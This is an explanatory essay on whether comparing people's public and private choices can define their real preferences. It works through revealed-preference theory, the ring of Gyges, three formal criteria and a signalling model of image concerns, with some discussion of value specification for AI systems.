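# Comparing Public and Private Choices to Define Underlying Preferences

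## Why public and private choices are compared

People often choose differently when others can see them. Economists use the difference to measure how much people care about their reputation. One proposal also uses it to define what a person really prefers. Under this proposal, whatever a person chooses both in public and in private counts as their real preference, and any difference is attributed to concern for their image. The proposal is relevant to economics, where researchers infer what people want from what they buy and give, and to the design of AI systems, where someone has to state what users value.

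Suppose an experimenter offers a woman, Ines, two options. She can take 100 euros in cash, or she can have the experimenter pay a larger sum to a charity that saves lives, in which case she goes home with nothing. She makes the choice twice. The first time she sits alone, marks a form that carries no name, and believes that nobody will ever connect the answer with her. That is a private choice. The second time she announces her decision to a room of people she will meet again. The sums are the same on both occasions, and so is the good that the donation would do. (An actual experiment with life-saving donations, which comes up later, has much the same shape.)

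If Ines gives both times, or takes the cash both times, her choice is audience-invariant, at least across these two settings. If she takes the cash alone and gives in front of the room, she is a switcher, a person whose choice changes with the audience. Someone who dreads looking pious may switch the other way, giving only when nobody will know.

Most of the difficulty comes from people who choose differently in public and in private. Suppose Ines takes the cash when alone but gives when watched. On one reading of the proposal, she has no established preference between the two options because her choice changed. On another, her private choice shows her real preference, which is for the cash. The formal versions of the criterion treat cases like hers differently.

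### What a choice reveals

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, hoping to free consumer theory from claims about what goes on in consumers' heads. If a shopper picks tea when she could have had coffee at the same price, the economist infers that she prefers tea. One choice is weak evidence, so the method also requires her choices to be consistent. If she picked tea when coffee was available, she should not pick coffee on another day when tea is available. When her choices are consistent enough, the economist can combine them into a ranking and use it to predict what she will do next and, with a further assumption, to say what would make her better off.

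An audience causes problems for this method even when the choices are perfectly consistent. Ines donates in front of other people, perhaps because she cares about the patients, or perhaps because she wants the others to think she does. An economist would record "donation over cash" in either case, but the two motives lead to different predictions about what she would choose in private.

If Ines switches, her choices are also inconsistent, because she picks cash over the donation on the first occasion and the donation over cash on the second. An economist can remove the inconsistency by describing the options more finely. Ines chose first between cash and an unseen donation, and later between being seen to take cash and being seen to give. These are four options rather than two, so she never faced the same pair twice. But anyone can make any set of choices consistent by including enough of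 the setting in the options, and then the economist can't infer anything about what Ines wants in one setting from what she does in another.

So anyone who compares public and private choices assumes that being watched is part of the setting and not part of what Ines chooses. This assumption is substantive, because most people want to be well thought of, and some want that more than 100 euros.

### The ring of Gyges

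The idea of removing the observers goes back at least to Book II of Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon tells Socrates about a Lydian shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges, who finds a gold ring that can make him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and seizes the throne. Glaucon predicts that a just man and an unjust man would act alike if each had such a ring. He argues from this that people are just only under compulsion, and that what passes for a just character is caution about being caught. He says he does not believe this himself and wants Socrates to refute it.

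The ring story outlines the public–private comparison, but the ring hides its wearer from judges as well as gossips. A man who steals once he is invisible may have been held back by fear of prison rather than concern for his reputation. The charity example avoids this problem. Nobody will punish Ines for keeping the 100 euros that the experimenter offered her, so if she behaves differently in front of the room, fear of the law is not the reason.

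Glaucon also proposes a harder test, in which the just man has a reputation for the greatest injustice and keeps it until death. If people thought him just, he would receive honours and gifts, and nobody could tell whether he acted for the sake of justice or for those rewards. People still watch him in this test, but they think badly of him. For Ines, the equivalent would be giving in front of people who despise charity. If she gave when unseen, in front of admirers and in front of these people, her giving would have been tested against a much wider range of audiences than the ring alone provides.

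In Book X, Socrates returns to the ring and says that the soul should do what is just whether or not it has the ring. He is demanding audience-invariance as a matter of how people ought to live, whereas Glaucon was predicting how they do live. The modern proposal needs both kinds of claim, a fact about behaviour and a reason to give that fact authority, and neither provides the other.

The gods and the wearer of the ring himself might also still judge what he does while invisible. Adeimantus, Glaucon's brother, raises the point that no one can hide from the gods, and the wearer still knows what he did.

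### Social image, self-image and signalling

Economists now call what the ring removes social image, which is what an audience infers about a person's character from what they do. The audience is anyone the chooser believes will learn of the choice and judge them by it. Ines therefore has an audience if she wrongly suspects that a camera is recording her, but not if a hidden camera records her without her knowledge. Privacy does not remove self-image, which is what a person infers about their own character from what they do. Even alone with her form, Ines may give because she would think less of herself if she took the cash.

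Both kinds of image depend on signalling. An act is a signal when it carries information about something others cannot observe directly, which it does because the act is easier for some people than for others. Giving up 100 euros is easier for Ines, all things considered, if she cares about the patients. People who see her give therefore raise their estimate of how much she cares. Once she knows they will, she has a second reason to give, which makes it harder to infer from her gift how much she cares.

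*Social Image and Economic Behavior in the Field* (Bursztyn and Jensen, 2017), a review of experiments and natural experiments outside the laboratory, defines people as having social image concerns when their well-being depends on what others infer about their "type" from their actions. The type can be any attribute a person may care about, such as wealth, piety or generosity. The public choice in a comparison is always made in front of a particular group, and groups differ in what they consider a good type. Within one school, some pupils may admire a classmate who studies hard while others punish that classmate for it.

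Much of the laboratory evidence comes from the dictator game. An experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a sum of money, and the dictator decides how much to pass to a second participant, who can neither refuse the split nor retaliate. A dictator who cared only about money would keep everything. Many give some away, but the amount is not a clear measure of generosity, because in the ordinary version of the game dictators know that the experimenter can see who gave what. Ines's choice is similar, except that the recipient is a charity and she cannot divide the money.

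Bursztyn and Jensen describe a study by the economist Patricia Funk of voting in Switzerland, which introduced optional voting by post. Before the change, neighbours could see who didn't come to the polling station. Afterwards, they could no longer infer much from an absence, since the missing citizen might have voted by post. Voting also became much easier, which on its own should have raised turnout. But overall turnout hardly changed, and it fell considerably in small communities, where neighbours would have noticed who came to vote and where their opinion probably mattered most. This pattern fits a concern for social image better than a concern for convenience.

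The reviewers conclude that more people in small communities had probably been voting only so that others would know of it, and not because they actually wanted to vote. The turnout figures support the first half of this conclusion fairly well, but the second half goes beyond them. The figures would be the same under several explanations of why a villager stopped voting once the neighbours could no longer tell. The villager may never have wanted to vote, may have wanted to take part in a village occasion that the postal ballot ended, or may have wanted all along to be a good citizen but needed to be seen by the neighbours to get out of the house.

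Bursztyn and Jensen take the same step in their general reasoning about experiments of this kind. They write that when peers cannot observe the outcome, people will choose "what they privately consider to be optimal". This is a sensible working assumption for detecting image concerns, because if behaviour changes when only visibility has changed, image concerns explain the change. But using private choices to define a person's values requires the quoted phrase to be true in a stronger sense.

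### Why designers of AI systems have a stake in this

Value specification means stating, or having a system learn, what an AI should treat as good for the people it serves. It is one part of the alignment problem, which Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe as ensuring that AI systems are properly aligned with an appropriate set of values. This description leaves open which values are appropriate. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on how AI systems might come to share human values, starts from the point that such systems will need at least a definition of "human values".

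A designer who lacks a definition can have the system learn from what people say and do, which is revealed preference on a large scale. But much of what people say and do about morality happens in front of others, and Wei Dai has argued that this is no accident. Forethought's notes to a podcast interview, *could ai help solve philosophy*, describe Dai as a computer engineer known for work in cryptography and for long-standing contributions to AI safety and decision theory. On 12 January 2026 Dai commented on MacAskill's essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), which recommends, among other things, that a society cultivate people's ability to reflect on their values and arrange its deliberations so that better arguments win. Dai objected that "morality/values is in large part a status game", and that people ignore this because talking about status tends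 to lower their own.

If Dai is right, a system that learns from public moral talk may learn what people want others to see rather than their underlying preferences. In an example from Bursztyn and Jensen, a woman in a conservative society takes a job outside the home, worries that others will now doubt her piety, and compensates with a conspicuous religious act. A system that counted such acts would rate her as more devout than her neighbours, even though the act reflects her decision to take the job.

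Dai's claim is strong, and the comment includes no measurements to support it. The claim is also easy to misuse. If we treat talk about status as proof that status matters, and silence about it as proof that people are hiding something, no observation could count against the claim. Comparing public and private choices can test at least one version of it. If people act morally to gain status at the moment of acting, much of their moral conduct should stop when nobody is there to grant it.

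Comparing public and private choices would not rule out another version of the status explanation. People may adopt values because those values earned respect in the group they grew up in, come to hold them sincerely, and act on them for the rest of their lives even when nobody is watching. Status would then explain why they have these values, even though their public and private choices would match. The comparison can detect only the influence of an audience present when the choice is made.

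A commenter on *Reminder*, an online essay on morality as an unsolved problem, suggests that people who work on alignment tend to picture the person an AI will serve as someone like themselves, who doubts their own values and is willing to think them through. An AI could help such a person by keeping them safe, gathering resources for them and leaving them to reflect. But the commenter asks what the real values are of someone who has no interest in philosophy and whose stated and revealed preferences shift, sometimes drastically, through ordinary contact with other people. The fallback is to empower that person anyway and hope for the best. The commenter thinks this could end as badly as a takeover by misaligned AI, since in both cases values that are close to random would shape the future.

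Audience-invariance is one possible answer to the commenter. It means discarding the part of a person's choices that changes because of what the people around them will think, and serving what is left, the residue. An AI system that manages Ines's money and has watched her only in public would send the 100 euros to the charity. A system built to follow her unseen choices would put the money in her account, though either decision might make her angry.

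Whether the second system has served her better depends on two questions. The first is whether the comparison can separate the effect of image from everything else that changes when the observers leave, since visibility seldom changes alone. Bursztyn and Jensen mention food assistance, where more people may claim benefits once an electronic card replaces paper stamps. The card is less embarrassing at the till, but it is also quicker to use and easier to keep, so a researcher who credited the whole increase to image would overstate image's effect. Similarly, Ines might hear others in the room praise the charity and learn that it does good work, which would change her choice even if she gave no thought to how she looked.

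But an experimenter might perfectly separate the effects of being observed from Ines's other motives and find that she still takes the cash whenever she is alone. Does that choice then show what she really values, and should others act on it for her sake, or does it show only what she does when nobody is watching?

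## Three ways to state the criterion

The proposal has three versions, which can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Under the agreement rule, giving is better for Ines than taking the cash only if she chooses to give no matter who is watching. Under the private-baseline rule, her preference is whatever she chooses when unseen, and her public choices are ignored. Under the model-based rule, a researcher measures how choices vary with visibility and calculates what Ines would choose if she did not care about her image, even if nobody has ever observed her choosing under those conditions.

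It is easy to slide from one version to another, because each is a way of taking out the audience's influence.

### Agreement across audiences

The agreement rule applies a general criterion that the economists Bernheim and Rangel devised for people whose choices are inconsistent. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (a 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2009) describes every choice situation as a set of options and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting that may affect what the person does but that a planner deciding on her behalf would treat as irrelevant. Examples in the paper include the time of the choice, which option is labeled "status quo", and a number that someone happens to mention beforehand. The paper doesn't list audiences, but an audience fits the definition if we accept that being watched is part of the setting. For Ines, the options are always the cash and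 the donation, and the ancillary condition is either "alone" or "in front of the room".

Bernheim and Rangel then define a relation, P*. They write x P* y, and say that x is "unambiguously chosen" over y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options and the ancillary condition. If Ines gives both alone and in front of the room, she unambiguously chooses the donation over the cash. If she switches, she has chosen each option when the other was available, so P* does not hold in either direction and the two options are unranked.

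Unranked options are different from equally good ones. If Ines were indifferent, an extra euro for either option would be enough to make her choose it in any setting. As a switcher, she might turn down an extra 50 euros to change her answer in the room, and also turn down the same offer when alone.

A ranking with gaps is still usable as long as it contains no cycles. Suppose a third option is a donation to Ines's old school. In pairwise choices, whatever the audience, she picks the charity over the cash, the cash over the school, and the school over the charity. Someone acting on these comparisons could keep replacing her current option with one she prefers, but every three swaps would return her to where she started.

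P* excludes such cycles because it also covers larger sets of options. If P* held for each of the three comparisons, Ines couldn't choose anything when offered all three options, because the charity would rule out the cash, the cash would rule out the school, and the school would rule out the charity. Bernheim and Rangel assume that a person chooses something from every set, so at least one of the three relations must fail. If she picks the charity, for instance, she has chosen it with the school available, so the school is not unambiguously chosen over it. The proof therefore needs her choices from sets of three as well as from pairs, and a researcher who has offered only pairs could still find a cycle.

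Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks as many options as any criterion can without implying that a person would have been better off picking something else from the same set. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) restate this result in *Behavioral Public Economics*, where they say that P* is the only relation that has no cycles, respects every unambiguous choice, and never classifies something the person chose as improvable.

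These guarantees apply only within the set of choices that the researcher has decided to count. This is a serious weakness of the agreement rule, because adding an audience can remove a ranking but never create one. Ines might give when alone, in front of friends and in front of colleagues, and take the cash only in front of people who despise charity, like the hostile audience in Glaucon's harder test. That one audience is enough to leave her options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if we counted every conceivable choice situation, inconsistencies might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". The researcher has to decide which audiences to count, and the rule provides no basis for that decision.

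We might ask Ines which of her choices should count. Bernheim and Rangel consider this approach for other kinds of inconsistency and reject it, because a choice between choices is just another choice situation. Ines would have to answer either alone or with somebody listening, and her answer might depend on whether somebody was.

### The private choice as a baseline

Another way to get a ranking for switchers is to exclude some of their choices, which Bernheim and Rangel call a refinement. If we exclude every public choice, and Ines chooses consistently in private, we can rank her options again. In this sense, the private-baseline rule is the agreement rule applied only to private choices.

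Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, calls the setting that remains after such pruning a revelatory frame, meaning one in which people's choices reflect their true preferences. A frame, in this literature, is a feature of the choice setting that affects behaviour but is not part of what people are choosing. His example is a sandwich shop that gives each customer a free apple or orange. Some customers take whichever fruit is closer to the till, so the owner can't learn which fruit they prefer while one is closer than the other. But the owner could place both baskets equally far away for a week and see what people take. If nothing else about the setting influences their choices, that arrangement is a revelatory frame.

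Goldin offers no general formula for finding one. He suggests removing the source of the bias, giving people more time or information, or watching what they do after they have practiced. The private-baseline rule uses the first method, with the audience as the source of bias.

An audience may not be a bias. *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science* (Woodford, 2017) describes a case where calling something a bias is easier to defend. Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky offered American consumers two kinds of light bulb at various prices, with and without facts about energy costs. They treated the informed group's choices as the true preferences because that group knew more about what they were buying, whereas Ines knows no more when she is alone than when she is in front of the room.

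The stricter grounds for discarding a choice concern understanding. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice situation in which the person misperceives the options. Bernheim and Taubinsky count a choice as a mistake only if the person reverses it in some other situation and misunderstood the options or their results when making it. Ines reverses her choice, but she misunderstands nothing in either setting. Anyone who discards her public choice therefore needs another reason, one that justifies giving private choices more authority.

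There may also be no underlying preference for a revelatory frame to reveal. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects to using people's "purified" preferences as a standard of correct choice because behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking of alternatives. If so, Ines's private choice is just the judgement she constructs when she is alone.

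### Calculating the choice at zero image concern

Woodford contrasts the search for one undistorted setting with a more ambitious method, in which a researcher uses a theory of decision-making to infer people's goals from their choices, without needing to observe an ideal choice. The model-based rule applies this method to the effects of an audience. The researcher varies how visible the choice is, fits an equation to the results, and computes what people would do if the equation's term for image concerns were zero. The equation usually comes from a signalling model, in which people weigh what an act does against what others will infer from it.

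The method is attractive because it doesn't require a perfectly private room, which may be impossible to build, but it needs several assumptions that the other two rules don't. Bernheim and Taubinsky set out the general ones. A stable preference has to underlie the behaviour, or the calculation recovers nothing. The researcher also needs the right model, but quite different models can often explain much the same choices, and economists have found it very hard to agree on one even when they know exactly how people choose.

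A third assumption, which is harder to test, is about which part of the equation is Ines's preference and which part distorts it. The equation would fit equally well if a good reputation were one of the things she wanted. Bernheim and Taubinsky warn of circular reasoning here, because a researcher identifies biased choices by their conflict with true preferences, and identifies true preferences from the unbiased choices. For the same reason, the researcher has to decide what "zero" covers. Setting visibility to zero removes social image but leaves Ines's self-image in place, unless the model has a separate term for it.

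### The three rules applied to 100 people

Suppose an experimenter makes Ines's offer to 100 people, of whom 40 give in private and 60 give in public, and that an audience never makes anyone less generous. Then everyone who gives in private also gives in public, so there are 40 constant givers. The 40 people who keep the cash in public must also keep it in private, so there are 40 constant keepers. The other 20 are switchers, who keep the cash in private and give in public.

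The agreement rule ranks giving higher for the constant givers and cash higher for the constant keepers, and it leaves the switchers' options unranked. The private-baseline rule ranks cash higher for the switchers too, because they kept it when alone.

The model-based rule needs a scale of visibility, on which the public setting is 1 and a setting with no audience is 0. Suppose the experimenter could still work out who gave in this experiment's "private" setting, so that its visibility is one half. The public setting has 20 more givers than the private one. If giving rises linearly with visibility, the number of givers would fall by the same amount between one half and 0, leaving 20 people who give at zero visibility.

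| Rule | Giving is better | Cash is better | Unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Private baseline | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Model-based, private setting at half visibility | 20 | 80 | 0 |

In the last row, the model-based rule classifies half of the constant givers as preferring the cash, even though they gave in both settings that the experimenter ran. P* never overrules a choice in this way. If the experimenter had also run a setting with no audience, and those 20 people had kept the cash there, they would count as switchers and the agreement rule would leave their options unranked.

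Without that third setting, the figure of 20 depends on the straight line and on the guess that the private setting has half of full visibility. If it has a quarter, the same line gives about 33 givers at zero visibility, and if it has six tenths, the line gives 10. Above two thirds, the line gives fewer than zero givers, which is impossible, so either the guess or the line must be wrong. Bernheim and Taubinsky argue that if a person would not make a choice under any conceivable circumstances, there is no empirical basis for calling it their preference. A calculated choice is therefore best read as a prediction about a setting that somebody could, at least in principle, create and test.

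The counts also depend on the assumption that an audience never makes anyone less generous, which is false for people who give only in private because they dread looking pious. Without this assumption, suppose g people are constant givers. Then 40 − g people give only in private and 60 − g give only in public. Subtracting these three groups from 100 leaves g constant keepers. Any value of g from 0 to 40 fits the totals. If g is 40, the counts match the figures above. If g is 0, 40 people give only in private and the other 60 give only in public, so nobody is constant. The agreement rule could therefore rank the options for 80 people or for none with the same two experimental totals.

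These are the least informative totals possible. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020), Goldin and Reck consider the case where the share who choose an option in one setting equals the share who reject it in the other, as with the 40 private givers and 40 public keepers here. They show that unless we assume the setting pushes everyone the same way, the data are compatible with anywhere from nobody to everybody preferring to give.

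The agreement rule therefore needs more than one sample of people choosing in private and a separate sample choosing in public. The experimenter could have each person choose twice and count the switchers. But Goldin points out that people may choose differently in one setting if they have already chosen in another. Ines, for example, may want her public answer to match the form she has just filled in. Separate samples can at least expose some failures of the assumption. If giving falls in front of an audience within any subgroup, such as pupils whose classmates mock charity, some people in it give less when watched. A rise in every subgroup is weaker evidence for the assumption, since giving can rise overall in a subgroup even if some of its members give less.

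### From constant choosers to switchers

Someone may have to act on behalf of the 20 switchers even though the agreement rule provides no ranking for them. Goldin and Reck's method is meant for cases like this, where the researcher doesn't trust either setting to reveal everyone's preferences.

The method starts with the constant choosers, who would choose the same option in both settings, and makes four assumptions. The researcher assigns people to settings at random, or the assignment is equivalent to random. The setting affects what people choose but not what they prefer. It pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. Constant choosers prefer the option they choose. Under these assumptions, the people who choose against the push are all constant choosers. In our example, these are the 40 who keep the cash in public and the 40 who give in private. The share of constant choosers who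 prefer giving is therefore 40 / (40 + 40), or one half.

Inferring the switchers' preferences requires a further assumption about how people's preferences are related to their tendency to switch. The simplest assumption is that they are unrelated. Then half of the switchers also prefer giving, which makes 10 of the 20 switchers and 50 of all 100 people.

A weaker version assumes only that preference and switching are unrelated among people with the same observable characteristics. Suppose the 100 people consist of 44 older participants (30 constant givers, 10 constant keepers and 4 switchers) and 56 younger ones (10 constant givers, 30 constant keepers and 16 switchers). Three quarters of the older constant choosers prefer giving, so we attribute that preference to 3 of the 4 older switchers. Only a quarter of the younger constant choosers do, so we attribute it to 4 of the 16 younger switchers.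 The estimated number of switchers who prefer giving falls from 10 to 7, because most switchers are young and most young constant choosers keep the cash.

Goldin and Reck apply the method to a company that changed its pension plan from opt-in to automatic enrolment in 1998. About 49 per cent of employees took part under the old arrangement and 86 per cent under the new one. By the reasoning above, 63 per cent of employees were constant choosers, and 78 per cent of those preferred to be in the plan. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimate that 71 per cent of the switchers preferred it as well. They also try a different assumption about who switches, that employees overrode the default only when enough was at stake for them, and the estimate from the same data drops to 56 per cent.

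With audiences, that assumption looks doubtful. People who care a great deal about the patients will give whether or not anyone is watching, and people who badly need the 100 euros will keep the money. The switchers are more likely to be people without strong feelings, so the constant choosers may be a poor guide to their preferences. The assumption that constant choosers prefer what they choose may also be false. If the experimenter can see who gave in the "private" setting, some people may give in both settings because someone is watching in both.

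The method is also hard to reconcile with the private-baseline rule. All 20 switchers kept the cash when alone, yet under the simplest version of the method, 10 of them prefer giving. Such a result makes sense for pension plans because inertia can distort choices under either arrangement, keeping people out of opt-in plans and in opt-out plans. Being alone doesn't obviously push anyone towards keeping the cash, although temptation might. Anyone who applies Goldin and Reck's method to audience effects must therefore assume that privacy can distort choices too.

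Goldin's essay includes a formula for cases where a researcher trusts some setting. To find the share of switchers who prefer giving, it subtracts the number who give in private from the number who give in the trusted setting, then divides by the difference between public and private giving. If 45 people gave in a trusted third setting, the share would be (45 − 40) / (60 − 40), or a quarter. If the private setting is itself the trusted one, the numerator is zero, so the decision to trust it implies that every switcher prefers the cash, regardless of the data.

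### Whether an audience is a frame

So far the audience has counted as a frame. Under Goldin's definition, a frame must change what at least some people choose and be irrelevant to which option they prefer. An experiment can show that an audience changes choices, but not that it is irrelevant to preferences. Goldin gives the example of Bob, who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. If Bob's tastes change with the weather, the season is not a frame. If he would enjoy hot chocolate more all year round but picks it only in winter, the season is a frame. An observer who sees only his choices can't tell which is true and has to assume something about what matters to Bob.

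If being seen as generous is one of the things Ines is choosing, the audience changes her options, just as the weather changes the appeal of ice cream. Giving in public and giving in private are then different options, so she has not reversed any choice, and the agreement rule no longer applies as stated.

To separate the option from the setting, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision for Ines. The colour of a car would, so it belongs to the option. The time at which Ines chooses would not, because it refers to her as the chooser, so it belongs to the setting. A reputation for generosity mostly belongs to the setting too, since the room admires Ines for deciding to give and would have less reason to if the experimenter had decided for her. But some of the benefit might remain, because people who know only that Ines's money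 went to a hospital may think well of her without asking who sent it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line in different places, and claim only that their framework shows where the disagreement comes from.

A narrower reading still treats the audience as a frame for some people. Goldin and Reck allow a frame to make one option a real burden to choose, as long as it doesn't change which option the person would prefer to end up with. If Ines gives in public only to avoid a minute of embarrassment while she collects the cash, the embarrassment could be a burden of this kind, like having to fill in a tedious form. If she gives because she wants her neighbours to trust her for years afterwards, their trust is much more like part of the outcome she is choosing.

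Treating reputation as part of the option makes Ines consistent, but it limits what we can learn from her choices. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) shows that once a person's well-being may depend on features of the decision itself, each choice ranks the options only within the situation in which the person made it. We can't tell from Ines's choices, for instance, whether a seen donation is better for her than unseen cash. Treating reputation this way also creates problems for the other two rules. Her private choice is still her preference between the unseen options, but it is no longer evidence about the seen ones, and a researcher who sets the image term to zero removes something Ines wants.

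An experimenter could try to fill the gap by letting Ines choose whether to be seen, such as by offering to announce her gift to the room for 10 euros. But the experimenter would then know that she had paid for the announcement.

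## Modelling how an audience changes a choice

The model-based rule needs an equation that connects what people do in front of an audience with what they would do without one. Bénabou and Tirole (2006) proposed one in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, and several later models build on it. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people do good deeds for a mixture of reasons that observers can't see: they care about the result, they may be paid, and they want others to think well of them.

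*Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) simplifies this model to two types of people facing a yes-or-no decision, and uses it to predict behaviour in the donation experiment that Ines's choice resembles. The simplified version needs only arithmetic, but it shows why the effect of an audience can be hard to undo.

### The payoff from giving

In the two-type model, each person makes whichever choice has the higher payoff, where

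payoff = (v·e − c)·a + µ·E[v | a]

For Ines, the symbols mean the following:

- a is her choice, which is 1 if she gives and 0 if she takes the cash.
- e is the amount of good that the donation does. There is only one size of donation here, so we can set e to 1.
- v is how much she values that good, in euros, leaving aside what anyone thinks of her.
- c is what giving costs her, which is 100 euros.
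- E[v | a] is the observers' estimate of v after they see her choice. It is the average v among people who choose as she did.
- µ is the number of euros she would give up to raise that estimate by one euro.

Bénabou and Tirole treat µ as the product of how visible the choice is and how much the person cares about being thought generous. So µ is zero if nobody will learn what Ines did, or if she doesn't care whether others think she is generous. The same equation can describe self-image, with Ines's later self as the observer.

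Suppose half the people who receive the offer are high types, with v = 120, and half are low types, with v = 60. If µ is zero, the last term disappears, so giving is worth v − 100 and keeping the cash is worth 0. High types would gain the equivalent of 20 euros by giving, and low types would lose the equivalent of 40. In general, a person with no image concern gives exactly when v·e is at least c.

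This is the sense in which Bénabou and colleagues write that choices at µ = 0 "reveal true preferences". It follows from how they set up the equation, because only v, e and c then affect the choice. The equation also assumes that v stays the same when the audience arrives, which would be false if Ines heard the others praise the charity.

One private choice also reveals little about v. It shows only whether v is above or below 100, so someone who values the donation at 101 euros makes the same choice as someone who values it at 1,000. To learn more, the experimenter would have to vary the price.

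### From separating to pooling

Now suppose the same people choose in front of an audience that knows the price, how common each type is, and how much people care about their image. If only the high types give, the audience estimates v at 120 for anyone who gives and at 60 for anyone who keeps the cash. A low type who gave would lose the equivalent of 40 euros on the donation but raise the audience's estimate by 60, which is worth 60µ. Low types gain by imitating the high types if 60µ is more than 40, that is, if µ is above 2/3. Below that level they keep the cash and the audience can tell the types apart, an outcome economists call separating.

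The other extreme is pooling, in which different types act alike. Suppose that everyone gives. The audience learns nothing from a gift, so it estimates v at the overall average of 90. If the audience would assume that anyone who kept the cash was a low type, giving raises its estimate by only 30. Low types are then willing to give if 30µ is more than 40, or µ is above 4/3.

When µ is between 2/3 and 4/3, neither pattern is stable. If all the low types kept the cash, each would want to imitate the high types, and if they all gave, observers would learn so little from a gift that each would want to stop. In the stable outcome, just enough low types give to make the rest indifferent between giving and keeping the cash. Each low type gives with probability 1.5µ − 1, which rises from 0 at µ = 2/3 to 1 at µ = 4/3.

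For 100 people, 50 of each type, this gives the following results.

| µ | Number who give | Estimate of v for givers | Estimate of v for keepers | Image gain from giving, in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 75 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 1.2 | 90 | 93 | 60 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 90 | 60 (if anyone kept the cash) | 45 |

In the second row, people care about their image, but too little to change their decisions at this price, so they make the same choices in public as in private. A researcher who found no difference between public and private giving would be wrong to conclude that nobody cared what the audience thought.

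In the last row, all 100 people give in public, although half of them value the donation twice as much as the other half do. Fifty are constant givers and 50 are switchers, and we can tell which are which only from their private choices.

At a different price, private choices can reveal less than public ones. If the cash were 140 euros, nobody would give in private, because even the high types value the donation at only 120. With µ = 1, however, the high types would give in public and the low types would not. A high type would lose 20 on the donation and gain 60 in image, whereas a low type would lose 80 for the same gain. The high types would still privately prefer the cash, but a researcher could learn who values the patients' lives more only from the public choices.

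### Why the image part is not a fixed amount

The appeal that being watched adds to giving depends partly on who else gives, so a researcher cannot measure it once in euros and subtract it from every public choice. In the table, people care more about their image as µ rises from 1 to 1.2, but the image gain from giving stays at 40 euros. More low types give as µ rises, so the audience thinks less of each giver, and this exactly cancels the increase in concern.

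The same rows show that extrapolating with a straight line can fail badly. Suppose a researcher observes 75 givers at µ = 1 and 90 at µ = 1.2. A straight line through these points predicts zero givers at µ = 0, but 50 people would give. The earlier example of 100 people used such a line to estimate giving at zero visibility, and nothing in the signalling model supports it. The sharp corners at 2/3 and 4/3 arise because there are only two types, and a population with many values of v would produce a smoother curve. But that curve would still depend on how those values are distributed, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

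The image gain also depends on who else is in the group, so Ines's choice can change even when her values and image concern don't. If she is a low type and µ is still 1, she gives with probability one sixth when a quarter of the people are high types, one half when half are, and 1 when nine tenths are. She always gives in the last case because a gift places her among givers whose average v is 114, while keeping the cash would mark her as one of the few who don't care much.

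Observers' expectations matter even when the group is fixed. Suppose the offer is again 140 euros, half the people are high types, and µ is 0.5. If nobody is expected to give, the audience estimates v at the average of 90 for everyone who keeps the cash. A high type who gave would raise the estimate to 120, but that gain in image is worth only 15 euros to her, less than the 20 she would lose by donating. If the audience instead expects high types to give, it estimates v at 60 for anyone who doesn't. Giving then improves a high type's image by the equivalent of 30 euros, which more than covers the loss. Both patterns are stable, so the same people facing the same audience could end up in either. Bénabou and colleagues assume that people settle on the pattern that is better for both types, which here is the one where nobody gives. High types are better off in it too, because they don't have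 to donate to avoid looking like low types.

Bénabou and Tirole trace this kind of dependence to two quantities. Honour is the average v of people who take part minus the population average, and stigma is the population average minus the average v of those who abstain. The image gain from taking part is µ times the sum of the two. As more people take part, the new participants are less generous than the earlier ones, so honour falls. The remaining abstainers are also less generous on average, so stigma rises. Whether the sum rises or falls depends on the distribution of v.

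In the special case where v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages of the two groups are always half a unit apart, however many people take part. The image gain is then µ/2 in every situation, so a researcher who knew µ could subtract it.

If more of the population is instead towards the top of that range, with density 2v, the gap between the groups is one third when almost nobody takes part and two thirds when almost everyone does. With an image concern of µ = 6, the image benefit of taking part is then 2 when others abstain and 4 when they take part. If taking part costs 3.5, nobody would do it in private, since nobody values it at more than 1. In public, universal abstention is stable because even the keenest person would gain only 1 + 2 = 3 by taking part. Universal participation is also stable, because even a person with v = 0 avoids 4 units of stigma. The same private preferences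 can therefore lead to everyone or no one taking part in public, even though no one would do so in private.

Payment can also change what people infer from a good deed. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study by the economists Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52 per cent of the women and 28 per cent of the men agreed. An offer of about 7 dollars cut the women's rate to 30 per cent, while the men's rose to 37 per cent. When volunteers could give the money to charity, the women's rate returned to 53 per cent. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that payment deters people who care a lot about seeming generous, because it makes generous donors harder to tell from those who want the money. The figures fit this explanation if women care more about seeming generous than men do, which Bénabou and Tirole assume.

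So far everyone has had the same image concern, µ. When people differ in how much they care about their image, an audience has another reason to discount a good deed, because the person may be vain. Suppose that half of each type in the 100-euro example has µ = 0 and the other half has µ = 1.2. The 25 low types with µ = 1.2 all give, as do the 50 high types, which makes 75 givers. If everyone had the average µ of 0.6, only the 50 high types would give, so a researcher who knew the average but not how µ varied would predict the wrong number.

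The more public an act is, the more observers suspect it was done out of vanity. In a version of the model where people choose how much to contribute and differ in how much they care about their image, Bénabou and Tirole find that once visibility is high, contributions due to image grow only with the cube root of visibility. Making an act eight times as visible would then only double those contributions.

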